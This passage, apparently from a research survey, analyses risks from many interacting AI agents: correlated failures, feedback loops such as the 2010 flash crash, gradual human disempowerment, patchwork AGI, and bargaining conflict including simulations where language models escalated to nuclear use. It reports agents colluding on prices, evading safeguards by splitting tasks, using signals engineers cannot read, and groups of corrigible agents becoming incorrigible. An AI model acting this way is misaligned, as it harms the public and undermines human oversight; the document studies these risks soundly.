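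Nobody has measured ρ for the failures of agents in ordinary use, but indirect evidence suggests it is well above zero for agents that share a model. Anthropic ran a writers' workshop for its agents without suggesting any subjects, and several agents across separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic infers from this, and from the matching names and projects described earlier, that agents are also likely to share bad decisions.

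### What a test of one agent leaves out

Testing one agent can provide an estimate of *q* but not of ρ, because ρ describes pairs of agents. Testing all 10,000 agents on the same day may not reveal ρ either, because under the first pattern the test has a 99.9% chance of falling on an ordinary day. The tester would then find a failure rate of about 0.9% and conclude that the agents are slightly better than they are.

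To estimate ρ, a tester can give many agents the same inputs and count how often two of them fail on the same one. With *q* at 1%, a given pair fails together on 1 input in 10,000 if their failures are independent, and on about 11 in 10,000 if ρ is 0.1. The inputs must include whatever triggers the shared fault. If the trigger appears one day in 1,000, a tester who uses 100 days of real inputs has a 90% chance of missing it.

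Even a good estimate of ρ would not explain why the agents fail together. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that classifying or observing such failures cannot identify which conditions are enough to produce them. They propose building small populations and changing one rule of interaction at a time, such as what agents can see of one another's choices, whether they decide in turn or all at once, and how much they remember. In their experiment, agents read a news feed modelled on Moltbook, and the researchers varied each item's number of likes and position to find out which leads agents to converge on the same items. They also argue that because people design these rules, a platform might prevent some collective failures by changing them, without retraining any model.

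### Groups that overlook what one member knows

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that having several agents discuss a decision, which a company might do to catch errors, can introduce errors that a single well-informed agent would not make. Groups of four agents chose between two options in situations such as hiring someone or buying a property. The information shared by all four favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew showed that the other was better. To choose well, an agent had to realise that its private information mattered, and the others had to believe that agent despite an apparent consensus.

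Each model ran 400 such episodes. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority (at least three of four votes) in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the task itself was easy. If all four agents had voted by tossing coins, the better option would have won a majority 31% of the time. Discussion therefore added little in most groups and made the worst groups' decisions worse.

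Making agents trust one another more would help a group listen to its one informed member, but it would also help an agent that lies. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic concludes that no general level of trust solves both problems, and points to human institutions that make trust conditional, such as courts, which discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness.

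The strongest model did best in both experiments, which gives some reason for optimism. The experiments were also designed to be difficult, so the 17% to 36% range does not estimate how often groups decide badly at work. But an operator who adds three agents to check a fourth should test whether the group does better than one agent with all the data.

### Reactions that feed on reactions

Agents whose failures are independent can still cause a large failure if each responds to what the others do. Suppose a price falls by 1%, and trading agents respond by selling enough to push it down by a further *g*%. They respond to that fall in the same proportion, and so on. The total fall is

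1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*) percent, as long as *g* is below 1.

If *g* is 0.5, the price falls by 2% in total, and if *g* is 0.9, it falls by 10%. If *g* is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until something outside the loop stops it. Instructions that spread from agent to agent have the same threshold.

A market near the threshold can look stable for a long time. Suppose that 100 similar agents each add 0.009 to *g*, for a total of 0.9. Five more agents raise it to 0.945, and the same 1% shock then causes a fall of 18% instead of 10%. Each new agent would pass if tested alone, because an agent that adds 0.009 to *g* barely moves the price by itself.

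When prices fall, buyers who step in reduce *g*. If they all leave at once, the market loses the buying that kept it stable.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented failure of this kind involved much simpler software than today's agents. On May 6, 2010, share prices in the United States were already falling because of the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading, put the contracts' value at over $4 billion in *Crash Cart*.

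The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. This works if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. According to CNNMoney (2010), high-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first. As trading volume rose, the program sold more.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. If it had kept to 9% of trading volume, roughly 390,000 contracts changed hands in those thirteen minutes. Fundamental buyers, who buy to hold rather than to resell at once, had bought only about 50,000, and fundamental sellers had sold about 80,000. Much of the volume must have come from traders who repeatedly resold the same contracts, and the program responded to that volume as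 if it were demand.

At 2:40, the Dow Jones index was 3.9% below the previous day's close, and a few minutes later it was 9.2% below, according to preliminary figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the CFTC (2010). The fall of nearly 1,000 points briefly erased about $1 trillion in value.

At 2:45:28, a circuit breaker at the CME, the exchange where the E-Mini trades, automatically halted trading in it for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 while the price rose, which suggests that its selling was dangerous only as part of the loop. The Dow closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

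The pause did not prevent a second crisis, which began in individual shares at about 2:45. Traders who profit from price differences between markets had spread the disruption elsewhere within minutes, as Chilton describes. Many of the almost 8,000 securities traded that day fell by 5%, 10% or more before recovering, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

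The 2010 Flash Crash did not require any program to malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. Using records of every E-Mini transaction, they also found that these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Testing the traders' software on an ordinary day would therefore have shown the same behaviour.

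The comparison with AI agents has limits. The fund's program had no way to check whether a price made sense, whereas an agent might notice that a sound company's shares had lost most of their value and buy. That would dampen the loop, unless thousands of agents misread the situation in the same way. Recovery was also easier than it would be in most other settings, because the companies behind the shares had not changed in those few minutes. By contrast, food that spoils during a power cut is lost even if the power soon comes back. Futures trading also took place on an exchange with complete records and a way to halt trading. Even so, the two regulators took almost five months to publish their full account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Someone investigating a crash among agents that act for thousands of principals might lack such records and have no one to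 request them from.

### Services that everyone uses

Agents that run on different models with different instructions can still fail together if they rely on the same payment network, price feed or data centre. Suppose an agent needs ten services, each of which works 99.9% of the time. If the services fail independently, the agent is out of action about 1% of the time. If each of 10,000 agents had its own ten services, about 100 agents would be down at any moment. If they all used the same ten, all 10,000 would be down together about 1% of the time and none would be down otherwise, which is the case of ρ = 1. Each agent's own record of outages would look the same in both cases.

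Adding providers helps only if they have enough spare capacity to take over from one another. Suppose ten payment companies each run at 85% of capacity. If one fails and its customers switch, the other nine run at 94%. If a second fails, the remaining eight would need to run at 106%, so they would overload too. Agents could make this worse by switching within seconds, before anyone can add capacity or ask some users to wait.

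Failures have spread between interdependent infrastructure networks without any AI involved. Darius and colleagues cite the Italian blackout of 2003, in which the power failure spread to communication systems and the two networks' dependence on each other amplified the cascade.

### A power grid run by agents

Darius and colleagues imagine an electricity grid in which agents buy and sell power for households with solar panels. Other agents trade for companies that combine many small producers, forecast demand and balance the load. The agents have different principals, but all the electricity flows through one network.

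In the first part of the scenario, trading agents read a forecast, take it as a signal to buy, and push the price up slightly. Agents that follow price trends then buy too. Trade media report the rise, which sets off more buying. The price collapses when a power plant fails or some traders take their profits. One of the suggested triggers, a forecast of plentiful renewable power, is odd because more supply should lower the price. A forecast of a cold, windless week would fit the mechanism better.

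The scenario then adds two more kinds of trader. Some buy when prices seem too low and sell when they seem too high, which steadies the market. Others make small purchases to fake the start of a trend, wait for the trend-followers to buy, and sell to them at a profit. With all three kinds present, bubbles of different sizes keep forming and bursting, which makes planning very hard for anyone who has to buy power months ahead. Sellers' agents may also learn to keep prices high, as in the markets described earlier.

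The most serious part concerns the agents that keep the grid running. It has seven steps:

1. Agents adapt to local conditions without any overall coordination.
2. They develop their own signals, because these carry the necessary information with fewer messages.
3. Engineers cannot read the signals.
4. The signals suit normal conditions and may fail in unusual ones.
5. An attacker learns to imitate them, and security software misses this because normal traffic keeps changing.
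6. False signals, or a fault inside the system, break the agents' coordination.
7. Lines and plants fail one after another, and engineers take a long time to find out why.

Evidence supports some of the steps. Darius and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, whose agents communicated up to 30–40% less while voltage remained stable or improved. Operators therefore have a reason to want such signals, which makes the second step more plausible. Darius and colleagues also cite the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine that cut off about 225,000 households, which shows that attackers can cause a blackout but not that they would do it by imitating agents. Nobody has simulated the whole sequence. An operator could interrupt it early by requiring the agents to use a fixed format that people can read, though this would reduce efficiency somewhat.

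### A wrong label in the welfare system

The other scenario is slower, and no equipment fails. Citizens' agents submit claims for benefits, and government agents check them. As far as Darius and colleagues know, no welfare system uses interacting agents yet.

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. An agent labels her claim "high risk" because of her postcode and her type of work. Together these may stand in for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, though neither is one itself. The housing office passes the label, but not the reasons for it, to the employment service and the tax authority. Their agents treat the label as a fact about her, and because they use similar data and methods, they reach the same conclusion in their own assessments.

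When several agents flag the same claim as fraudulent, their agreement looks like confirmation to an official. Suppose 2% of claims are fraudulent, and each agent flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. A claim flagged by one agent has a 27% chance of being fraudulent. If three agents flag it independently, the chance is over 99%. But if the three agents always make the same mistakes, the second and third flags add no information, and the chance is still 27%. An official who trusts the agreement will then be wrong about nearly three-quarters of the people flagged.

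The agents then use the label to allocate resources. Suppose 5% of claims contain errors in each of two districts, and inspectors check 900 claims in the first and 100 in the second. They find 45 errors in the first and 5 in the second. If the agents allocate next year's inspections by the number of errors found, the first district will again get nine times as many, although its residents are no less honest. Comparing errors per inspection would prevent this.

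In the later stages, people who expect to be treated as suspects stop applying, and the system may classify the decline as falling need and cut the budget. Trust in the authorities collapses. Citizens' agents may withdraw on their behalf, and society splits into people the system serves and people who avoid it.

The early stages have a precedent in SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods, could pass its risk reports to other agencies, and did not tell the people concerned. The last stages are much more speculative. If each of the five stages after the first label has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a one in three chance of happening. At 50% each, the chance is one in 32. Someone ranking these harms should therefore rate wrongful refusals separately from the breakdown of social order,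 because the refusals need only the first few stages.

### How open an agent economy should be

Both scenarios assume that failures among agents affect people directly. According to *Virtual Agent Economies*, people can partly choose how much they do. The paper calls an agent economy permeable to the extent that it and the human economy affect each other. If agents pay one another in dollars for real goods, the agent economy is highly permeable, and a flash crash among agents could cause a crisis in the human economy.

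The paper argues for partly insulating the agent economy from the human one, and for designing that insulation in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person could react to one. It does not recommend full isolation, which would make the agent economy useless. One proposal is a separate currency for agents, with rules for exchanging it into ordinary money and perhaps human oversight of the exchange. Another is to divide agent markets into partly isolated sections, so that trouble in one is less likely to spread. According to the paper, the right degree of openness will probably differ by sector, and agents in high-risk sectors might first have to prove themselves in a sealed environment.

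A limit on currency exchange would work somewhat like the CME's pause, by giving people time to find out what had happened, but it would not protect people who already depended on the agents' market. If the currency lost half its value, a household with 2% of its wealth in it would lose 1% of its wealth, and one with 40% would lose 20%. The paper acknowledges that insulation depends on how much economic activity passes through the agents' market, so a barrier that works while the market is small may achieve little once the market is large.

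The greatest obstacle is that nobody controls permeability alone. A company that makes its agents use a restricted currency may lose customers to rivals whose agents pay in dollars, while the benefit of a more stable economy goes to everyone, including those rivals. The paper therefore argues that only joint action could prevent the open agent economy it expects. The argument about incentives is convincing, but the proposed barriers are untested, and a poorly designed currency could itself collapse.

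### Whether existing safeguards would be enough

A sceptic could argue, with some justification, that existing safeguards and the variety of models in use would contain most failures. Prices recovered within minutes in the 2010 flash crash, and CME Group (2010) maintains that its order limits, price bands and other controls worked as designed throughout the day, though it has an interest in saying so.

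Correlated failure is less likely when agents run on a variety of models. Suppose ρ is 0.1 between agents on the same model and 0 between agents on different ones. If five models each have a fifth of the market, two agents picked at random share a model 20% of the time. The average correlation falls to 0.02, and the standard deviation in the earlier example falls from 3.1 points to 1.4. But if one model has 80% of the market and four others have 5% each, two agents share a model 65% of the time, and the standard deviation is still 2.5 points. Different models may also share training data and sources of news, which would raise the correlation between them.

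Smaller failures also come more often. If each of five equally popular models fails completely one day in 1,000, at different times, a failure affects 2,000 of the 10,000 agents about one day in 200. A city that can cope with 2,000 failures is much better off than if every agent used the same model. But a city that can cope with only 500 has five times as many bad days, though each is less severe.

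Using a variety of models is a weaker defence against feedback loops. The traders in the 2010 flash crash had different software and aims, but their reactions still formed a loop. Variety also does not protect against an outage at a service that all the models use.

Circuit breakers work best where activity passes through a single point at which it can be stopped. An exchange can halt trading for five seconds with little disruption, but nobody can halt a negotiation among agents that deal with one another across hundreds of websites. A model's developer could switch off every agent that runs on it, but hospitals and shops that relied on those agents would then lose them all at once, which is the correlated failure the safeguard was meant to prevent.

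The sceptic may be right that safeguards contain most failures, but most of the danger may still come from the rest. Take the pattern in which all 10,000 agents fail one day in 1,000, and suppose that human staff can stand in for 200 agents a day. Over 1,000 days there are about 100,000 failures. The staff cover the 90,000 or so that occur on ordinary days, which is roughly nine in ten. The other 10,000 all happen on the same day, when the staff can cover only 200.

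## Slow loss of human control, and conflict between powerful agents

Prices and power supplies eventually recover from failures like those in the last section. People might never be able to undo the most severe harms, such as a loss of human control or a war between powerful agents. Nobody has observed either, so the case for working on them now depends on arguments about how they could happen. Three such arguments have separate premises, so someone who rejects one can still accept the other two.

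### Losing influence without a rebellion

Companies and governments delegate decisions to agents that are cheaper, faster or better than people. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) distinguish cases by how many people delegate and how many AI systems they delegate to. They question whether it is enough to solve the simplest case, in which one person delegates to one system. They also list human enfeeblement among the risks.

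In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term gradual disempowerment for a slow loss of human influence over society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their scenario, which doesn't require any agent to seek power. In the economy, agents replace workers and then take over management decisions. In culture, they produce a growing share of what people read and watch. In politics, officials rely on agents until the state works efficiently but no longer answers to voters. A government that needs its citizens' work has a practical reason to keep them healthy and educated, and that reason weakens once agents do the work.

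Competition drives the slow loss of human control. Suppose freight companies earn a profit of 4% of sales, and paying people to approve AI agents' plans costs them 3% of sales. A company that drops the approvals can lower its prices and win customers. Once its rivals do the same and prices fall by the amount saved, a company that still pays for approvals earns only about 1%. Each company has made a sensible choice and customers pay less, but nobody has decided whether people should still be able to overrule the agents that run the country's freight.

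A monopolist might also drop the approvals to save money, but the extra pressure from rivals that have already delegated makes this a population risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk that no single agent or event causes.

### Whether people could take control back

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their practical influence over important decisions and never again have a realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions to AI agents is therefore not enough on its own. The probability of permanent disempowerment is the chance that people lose influence multiplied by the chance that, having lost it, they can't regain it. If those chances were 30% and 10%, the probability would be 3%.

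The main objection is to the second number, because owners can replace their agents and voters can change the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the scenario, argues that if agents earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. It also argues that agents may make most films and news, but people with money will still decide what sells. Finally, it suggests that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and then agree to prevent it.

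In that world, most people could still lose their influence to a small group that owns the capital and controls the state. The notes accept this danger but treat it as a concentration of power among humans. Their guess is that, if developers have solved alignment, a future in which every human loses power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Another argument in the notes is that a slow process leaves time to study and correct it, perhaps with AI's help, which is a reason to work on faster risks first.

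One reply to this objection is that companies and states pursue goals of their own. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* describes a hypothetical world in which individuals have 60% of the agency, companies 20% and states 20%, and everyone then gets a loyal AI representative. Suppose these representatives double what individuals can do, while companies and states, with more money and data, use agents to do five times as much as before. The individuals' share falls to 37.5%, although every representative is loyal. The multipliers are invented, but they show how people can get better agents and still end up with a smaller share of agency.

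People can also lose the ability to take work back from AI agents while they still have the right to. Suppose a company had 100 planners before agents took over their work, and every year a fifth of those who remain leave the trade. About 51 could return to their old jobs after three years, but only about 11 after ten. A company that tried to go back to human planners on its own would also have higher costs than its rivals. A law requiring every company to go back would remove that disadvantage, but it might not cover foreign rivals, and it wouldn't bring back the planners who had left.

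Jedlička raises a different objection, that society in the scenario slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, while real societies also have strikes, political movements and panics. He expects such reactions to redirect or reverse the process, or to cause serious conflict themselves, possibly before advanced AI arrives. They make a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but the opposition could still lose. Jedlička uses his historical analogies only to illustrate patterns.

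The existing evidence covers only small parts of the argument. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied disempowerment in real conversations with language models, such as users coming away with a distorted picture of reality. It does not count deference to a model as harmful in itself. It describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural than what happens to single users, so its findings can't show whether a ministry could take back control of its decisions. Forecasts don't supply the missing evidence. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant cited gradual disempowerment to justify a 10% chance of catastrophe under present policies and 5% with modest measures, but gave no calculation.

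The most informative early sign would be a company, ministry or electorate trying to take back a task it had delegated to agents and failing, because too few people knew how to do the work or because rivals would ruin whoever took tasks back first. Organisations can look for this in advance by running a delegated service without its agents for a week and recording what stops. If large organisations regularly passed such drills ten years after delegating, the argument that humans could slowly lose control would be much weaker.

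### General intelligence assembled from specialised agents

The second argument is that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of specialised agents that can together do whatever people routinely do, before any single model can (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025, *Distributional AGI Safety*).

Their example is a financial report. One agent finds company filings and news, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and assembles the report. None of these agents could have produced the report alone. With enough specialists, the network could cover most kinds of mental work even though each agent does only a little of it.

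Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure to build such networks. The strongest models cost too much for most tasks, which creates demand for cheap specialist models. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent help agents connect to tools and to one another. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later. The patchwork could also include people who carry out narrow tasks, as long as the agents set the objectives.

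The danger is that a network of agents might become more capable without anyone noticing. A developer can test a model before releasing it, but an open network has no developer or release date. The change could also be sudden. Suppose a difficult job needs 20 handoffs between agents, and each handoff works 95% of the time. If failures are independent and nothing corrects them, the network finishes the job 36% of the time. If a better coordinating program raises each handoff's success rate to 99%, the network finishes the job 82% of the time, even though the specialist agents haven't changed.

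### Do networks beat the best single model?

The same handoffs are a reason to doubt that groups of agents outperform single agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that, given the same number of reasoning tokens, single agents consistently matched or outperformed groups on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning. The paper attributes many of the reported advantages of groups to extra computation that earlier comparisons had not counted.

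Its theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let *X* be a set of documents, *Y* one agent's summary of them, and *Z* the conclusion of a second agent that sees only the summary. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

If the first agent's summary leaves out a footnote about a lawsuit, the second agent cannot recover it. A single agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly avoids that loss. Real agents often use long documents poorly, and the paper predicts that groups become competitive with a single agent when this happens or when the groups can use more computation.

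*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) says that experiments have not yet settled when a group of agents does better than one strong model with tools. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers have so far derived their scaling principles without involving users, and it places the burden of proof on the group design when agents serve users.

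These doubts weaken the claim that networks will form because they are efficient, but an inefficient network could still be dangerous. An open network isn't limited to a single agent's budget, because thousands of principals each pay for their own agents. Together, those agents may also have data, logins and equipment that no single agent has.

Progress in single models is a stronger reason to doubt the hypothesis. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person up to about three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The hypothesis fails if one model becomes generally capable before the patchwork does. Networks of such models would still need oversight, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge.

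Researchers have seen groups of agents with abilities that their members probably lacked, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but only in narrow fields. Extrapolating from these cases means assuming that such abilities will spread to most kinds of mental work and that the network of agents will last. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable, closely connected clusters form.

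A fair test would give the best single agent the same budget as the whole network. Suppose the agent then solves 120 of 200 tasks in ten fields, while the network solves 160. If the 40 additional tasks are all in programming, the network's advantage is limited to programming. If they are spread across all ten fields, and the network keeps its lead when stronger single models appear, the hypothesis should rank much higher on the list. The test would be hard to run on an open network, because no single operator can see all of it.

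### Why agents might fight when a deal is available

The third argument assumes that agents will already have real power. Clifton (2020) set out a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, for preventing conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. Conflict destroys things that both sides value, so some agreement should leave both better off. Clifton draws on game theory and international relations to examine why they might not reach it.

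Suppose that agents A and B bargain for two rival states over a shipping strait worth 100 to each state. If the states fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole strait and loses 20 whether or not it wins. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 30, such as an even split, which gives each 50.

Now suppose either agent can bind itself in advance to accept nothing less than 60, for example by handing the negotiation to a second agent whose instructions nobody can change. If only A does this, B does better to take the remaining 40 than to fight for 30. But if both do it, their demands add up to 120 and they fight. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

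| | B stays flexible | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A commits to 60 | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

Each agent does best if it alone commits. If they choose at the same time, one equilibrium (where neither gains by changing only its own behaviour) is for each to commit half the time. They then fight in a quarter of cases, and each gets 45 on average, less than it would get from always splitting the strait evenly. This happens even though neither agent is confused or malicious, and both know all the numbers.

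Being able to make commitments can also prevent the fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Clifton's agenda, gives the example of an AI that cooperates only if the other AI has committed to the same strategy. Here, each agent could commit to demanding 60 unless the other has adopted the same rule, in which case both accept 50. Two agents with this rule would not fight if each could verify the other's commitment. The Center warns that commitments may also lock in incompatible demands, as in the bottom right of the table.

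Agents may also fight because they cannot commit to a promise. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. Fighting would then be worth 70 to A, so B could expect 30 at most from a settlement, and perhaps almost nothing. A would promise now to keep the even split, but if nothing can hold A to that promise, B has reason to fight this year, while fighting is still worth 30. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem.

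In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that commitment problems would be especially likely between humanity and artificial general intelligence. He also expects information failures, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. In the example, if each side wrongly believed it had an 80% chance of winning, each would expect 60 from fighting, and no division could give both that much. Goldstein writes about conflict between AI and people, so his argument applies only by analogy to agents that bargain with each other. Copies of one model, for instance, might estimate each other's strength quite well.

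Even if no government would give an agent the authority to start a war, an agent that advises a government could influence the decision. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but that defence ministries around the world are exploring AI as an aid to judgement in a crisis. Smaller conflicts, such as automated retaliation between companies or between cyber defences, would require agents to have less authority, but would also do less damage.

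### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games in seven kinds of crisis. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, and a side's action did not have to match its stated intention. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

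In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule escalated two of GPT-5.2's less extreme moves to all-out war. The models never used any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models often behaved like two agents that had both committed to 60.

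GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline but won six of eight when there was one, because it became far more aggressive as time ran out. An evaluator who had tested it only without deadlines would have called it restrained.

Believable threats did not have a consistent effect. Two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, escalated rapidly, and finished their game in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, yet they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game, so the difference may partly reflect the scenarios.

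Several features of the design probably encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, even those that reached all-out nuclear war, so a model could gain from a war that would ruin both sides in reality. In terms of the bargaining example, the game understated the losses from fighting. The briefings described one leader as unpredictable and, in some scenarios, told a side that its opportunity might not come again. Models cited both points to justify aggressive moves. Accidents could only make a crisis worse, and 86% of the games had at least one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate a deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

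People did not play the same games, so the results can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human players. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. Rivera and colleagues also found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The three studies agree, which is some evidence of a real tendency, but if framing matters that much, none of their rates should be used as a forecast. The models tested are also no longer the newest. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes arms control and non-proliferation scenarios, which could give models more chances to show restraint.

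So far, language models have threatened and escalated in games, and selling agents have threatened price wars in simulated shops. Extrapolating from these results to real conflict assumes that agents will have enough authority to carry out such threats on a large scale, and that real stakes will not make them or their principals more careful. The argument would become much more urgent if a government or a large company let agents retaliate without a person's approval, especially if rivals then did the same.

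Researchers could learn more before that happens by repeating Payne's games with neutral briefings, human players for comparison, and a rule that both sides lose an all-out nuclear war. If current models still never conceded, the games' design could no longer explain most of the result. If they began to compromise about as often as people do, the simulations would give the argument little support, although the bargaining problem would remain.

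## Judging how strong the evidence is

Anyone who ranks these harms has to estimate their likelihood from very different kinds of evidence, such as an argument about gradual loss of control and the logs of a break-in at Hugging Face. Grading the evidence first makes the estimates less arbitrary.

Grading starts with a claim precise enough to be proved false. "AI agents will collude" is too vague, because collusion in simulated shops, which has already happened, would satisfy it. A better claim is that language-model agents will hold prices in some real retail market 5% above the competitive level before 2029, without messaging one another. The analyst then sorts the evidence for the claim into five grades and checks each study for faults. For incidents, she also asks how many interactions passed without one. After these steps, she chooses a probability, or a wide range if the evidence is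 limited.

### Five grades of evidence

**Formal argument.** A proof shows what follows from its assumptions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) models agents as programs that can halt, make requests or send one another messages, and concludes that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system of safe agents need not be safe. Suppose one agent copies a customer list into a shared folder, and another publishes everything in that folder. Each would be harmless alone. One such case disproves a general guarantee that safe agents make a safe system, but it doesn't show how many real systems contain one.

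Proofs also depend heavily on their assumptions. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each be corrigible (willing to let people correct them or shut them down) and still be incorrigible as a group. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) identifies cases in which giving agents the right beliefs about their situation and about how rational the human is makes them corrigible. Both results can be true, so an analyst has to check which assumptions fit the system she is worried about.

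A game with few rules can isolate a cause. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same one of two words. Groups running on Qwen or Phi models settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his", although single agents on all four models had started with nearly the same preference. The difference must have come from how the agents responded to one another. The experiment doesn't show whether agents would influence one another in the same way when approving mortgages.

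A **realistic testbed** is a closed, repeatable environment where researchers study interacting agents that have many things to do. In Vending-Bench Arena, for example, agents must discover for themselves that a cartel is profitable. When they do, this shows that agents can find the harmful option unprompted. They may choose it at a different rate outside the testbed, where there are lawyers and real customers.

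In a **controlled test on live systems**, researchers attack or observe agents that have real accounts, memories and principals. Such a test can show that the defences in place fail, but it doesn't measure how often agents fail. *Agent Failure Taxonomy*, a summary of *Agents of Chaos*, counts ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour in 16 case studies. The researchers spent two weeks looking for failures, so ten in 16 is not a failure rate.

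**An incident in ordinary use** shows that something can happen outside a laboratory. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, showed that real attackers could divide a harmful task among agents and get past a commercial product's safeguards. The cause of an incident is seldom certain, though, because nobody can rerun it with one agent removed.

The Hugging Face attack falls between two grades of evidence. It did real damage, so it is good evidence of severity. But the agents were taking a test under unusual conditions, so it is weaker evidence of how often customers' agents would do the same.

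The grades rank evidence by how closely it resembles ordinary use, not by strength. We may learn more about a cause from a simple game than from ten incidents. Evidence from several grades is more useful than many studies of one kind, because different kinds of study are unlikely to share the same faults. The evidence on tacit collusion includes a formal condition, pricing games, simulated shops and data from German petrol stations, although the stations used simpler software. The case for gradual disempowerment rests mostly on arguments, so its probability range should be much wider.

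### Faults to look for

Small changes in wording can alter what agents do. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli gives this as one of her objections to testing agents with classic games. Agents react to a game's description as well as its payoffs, and their training data probably includes the famous games. An agent that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may be repeating what people write about prisoner's dilemmas. A tester can check for this by rewording each task. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least five paraphrases.

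Most experiments also use copies of one model. If the correlation between two copies' failures is 0.1, then by the variance formula given earlier, testing 10,000 copies at once estimates their failure rate about as precisely as testing ten independent agents. Results from one model also may not carry over to another, as the groups that settled on "her" and "his" show.

A test group can be too small to show an effect. For one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred the first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second. A researcher who tested only pairs of agents would have missed the reversal. Using Qwen and another pair of words, Flint and colleagues found that group size still mattered at around 10,000 agents. They simulated groups this large by recording how the model responded in every possible situation and drawing each agent's responses from that record, which takes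 far less computation than running the model each time.

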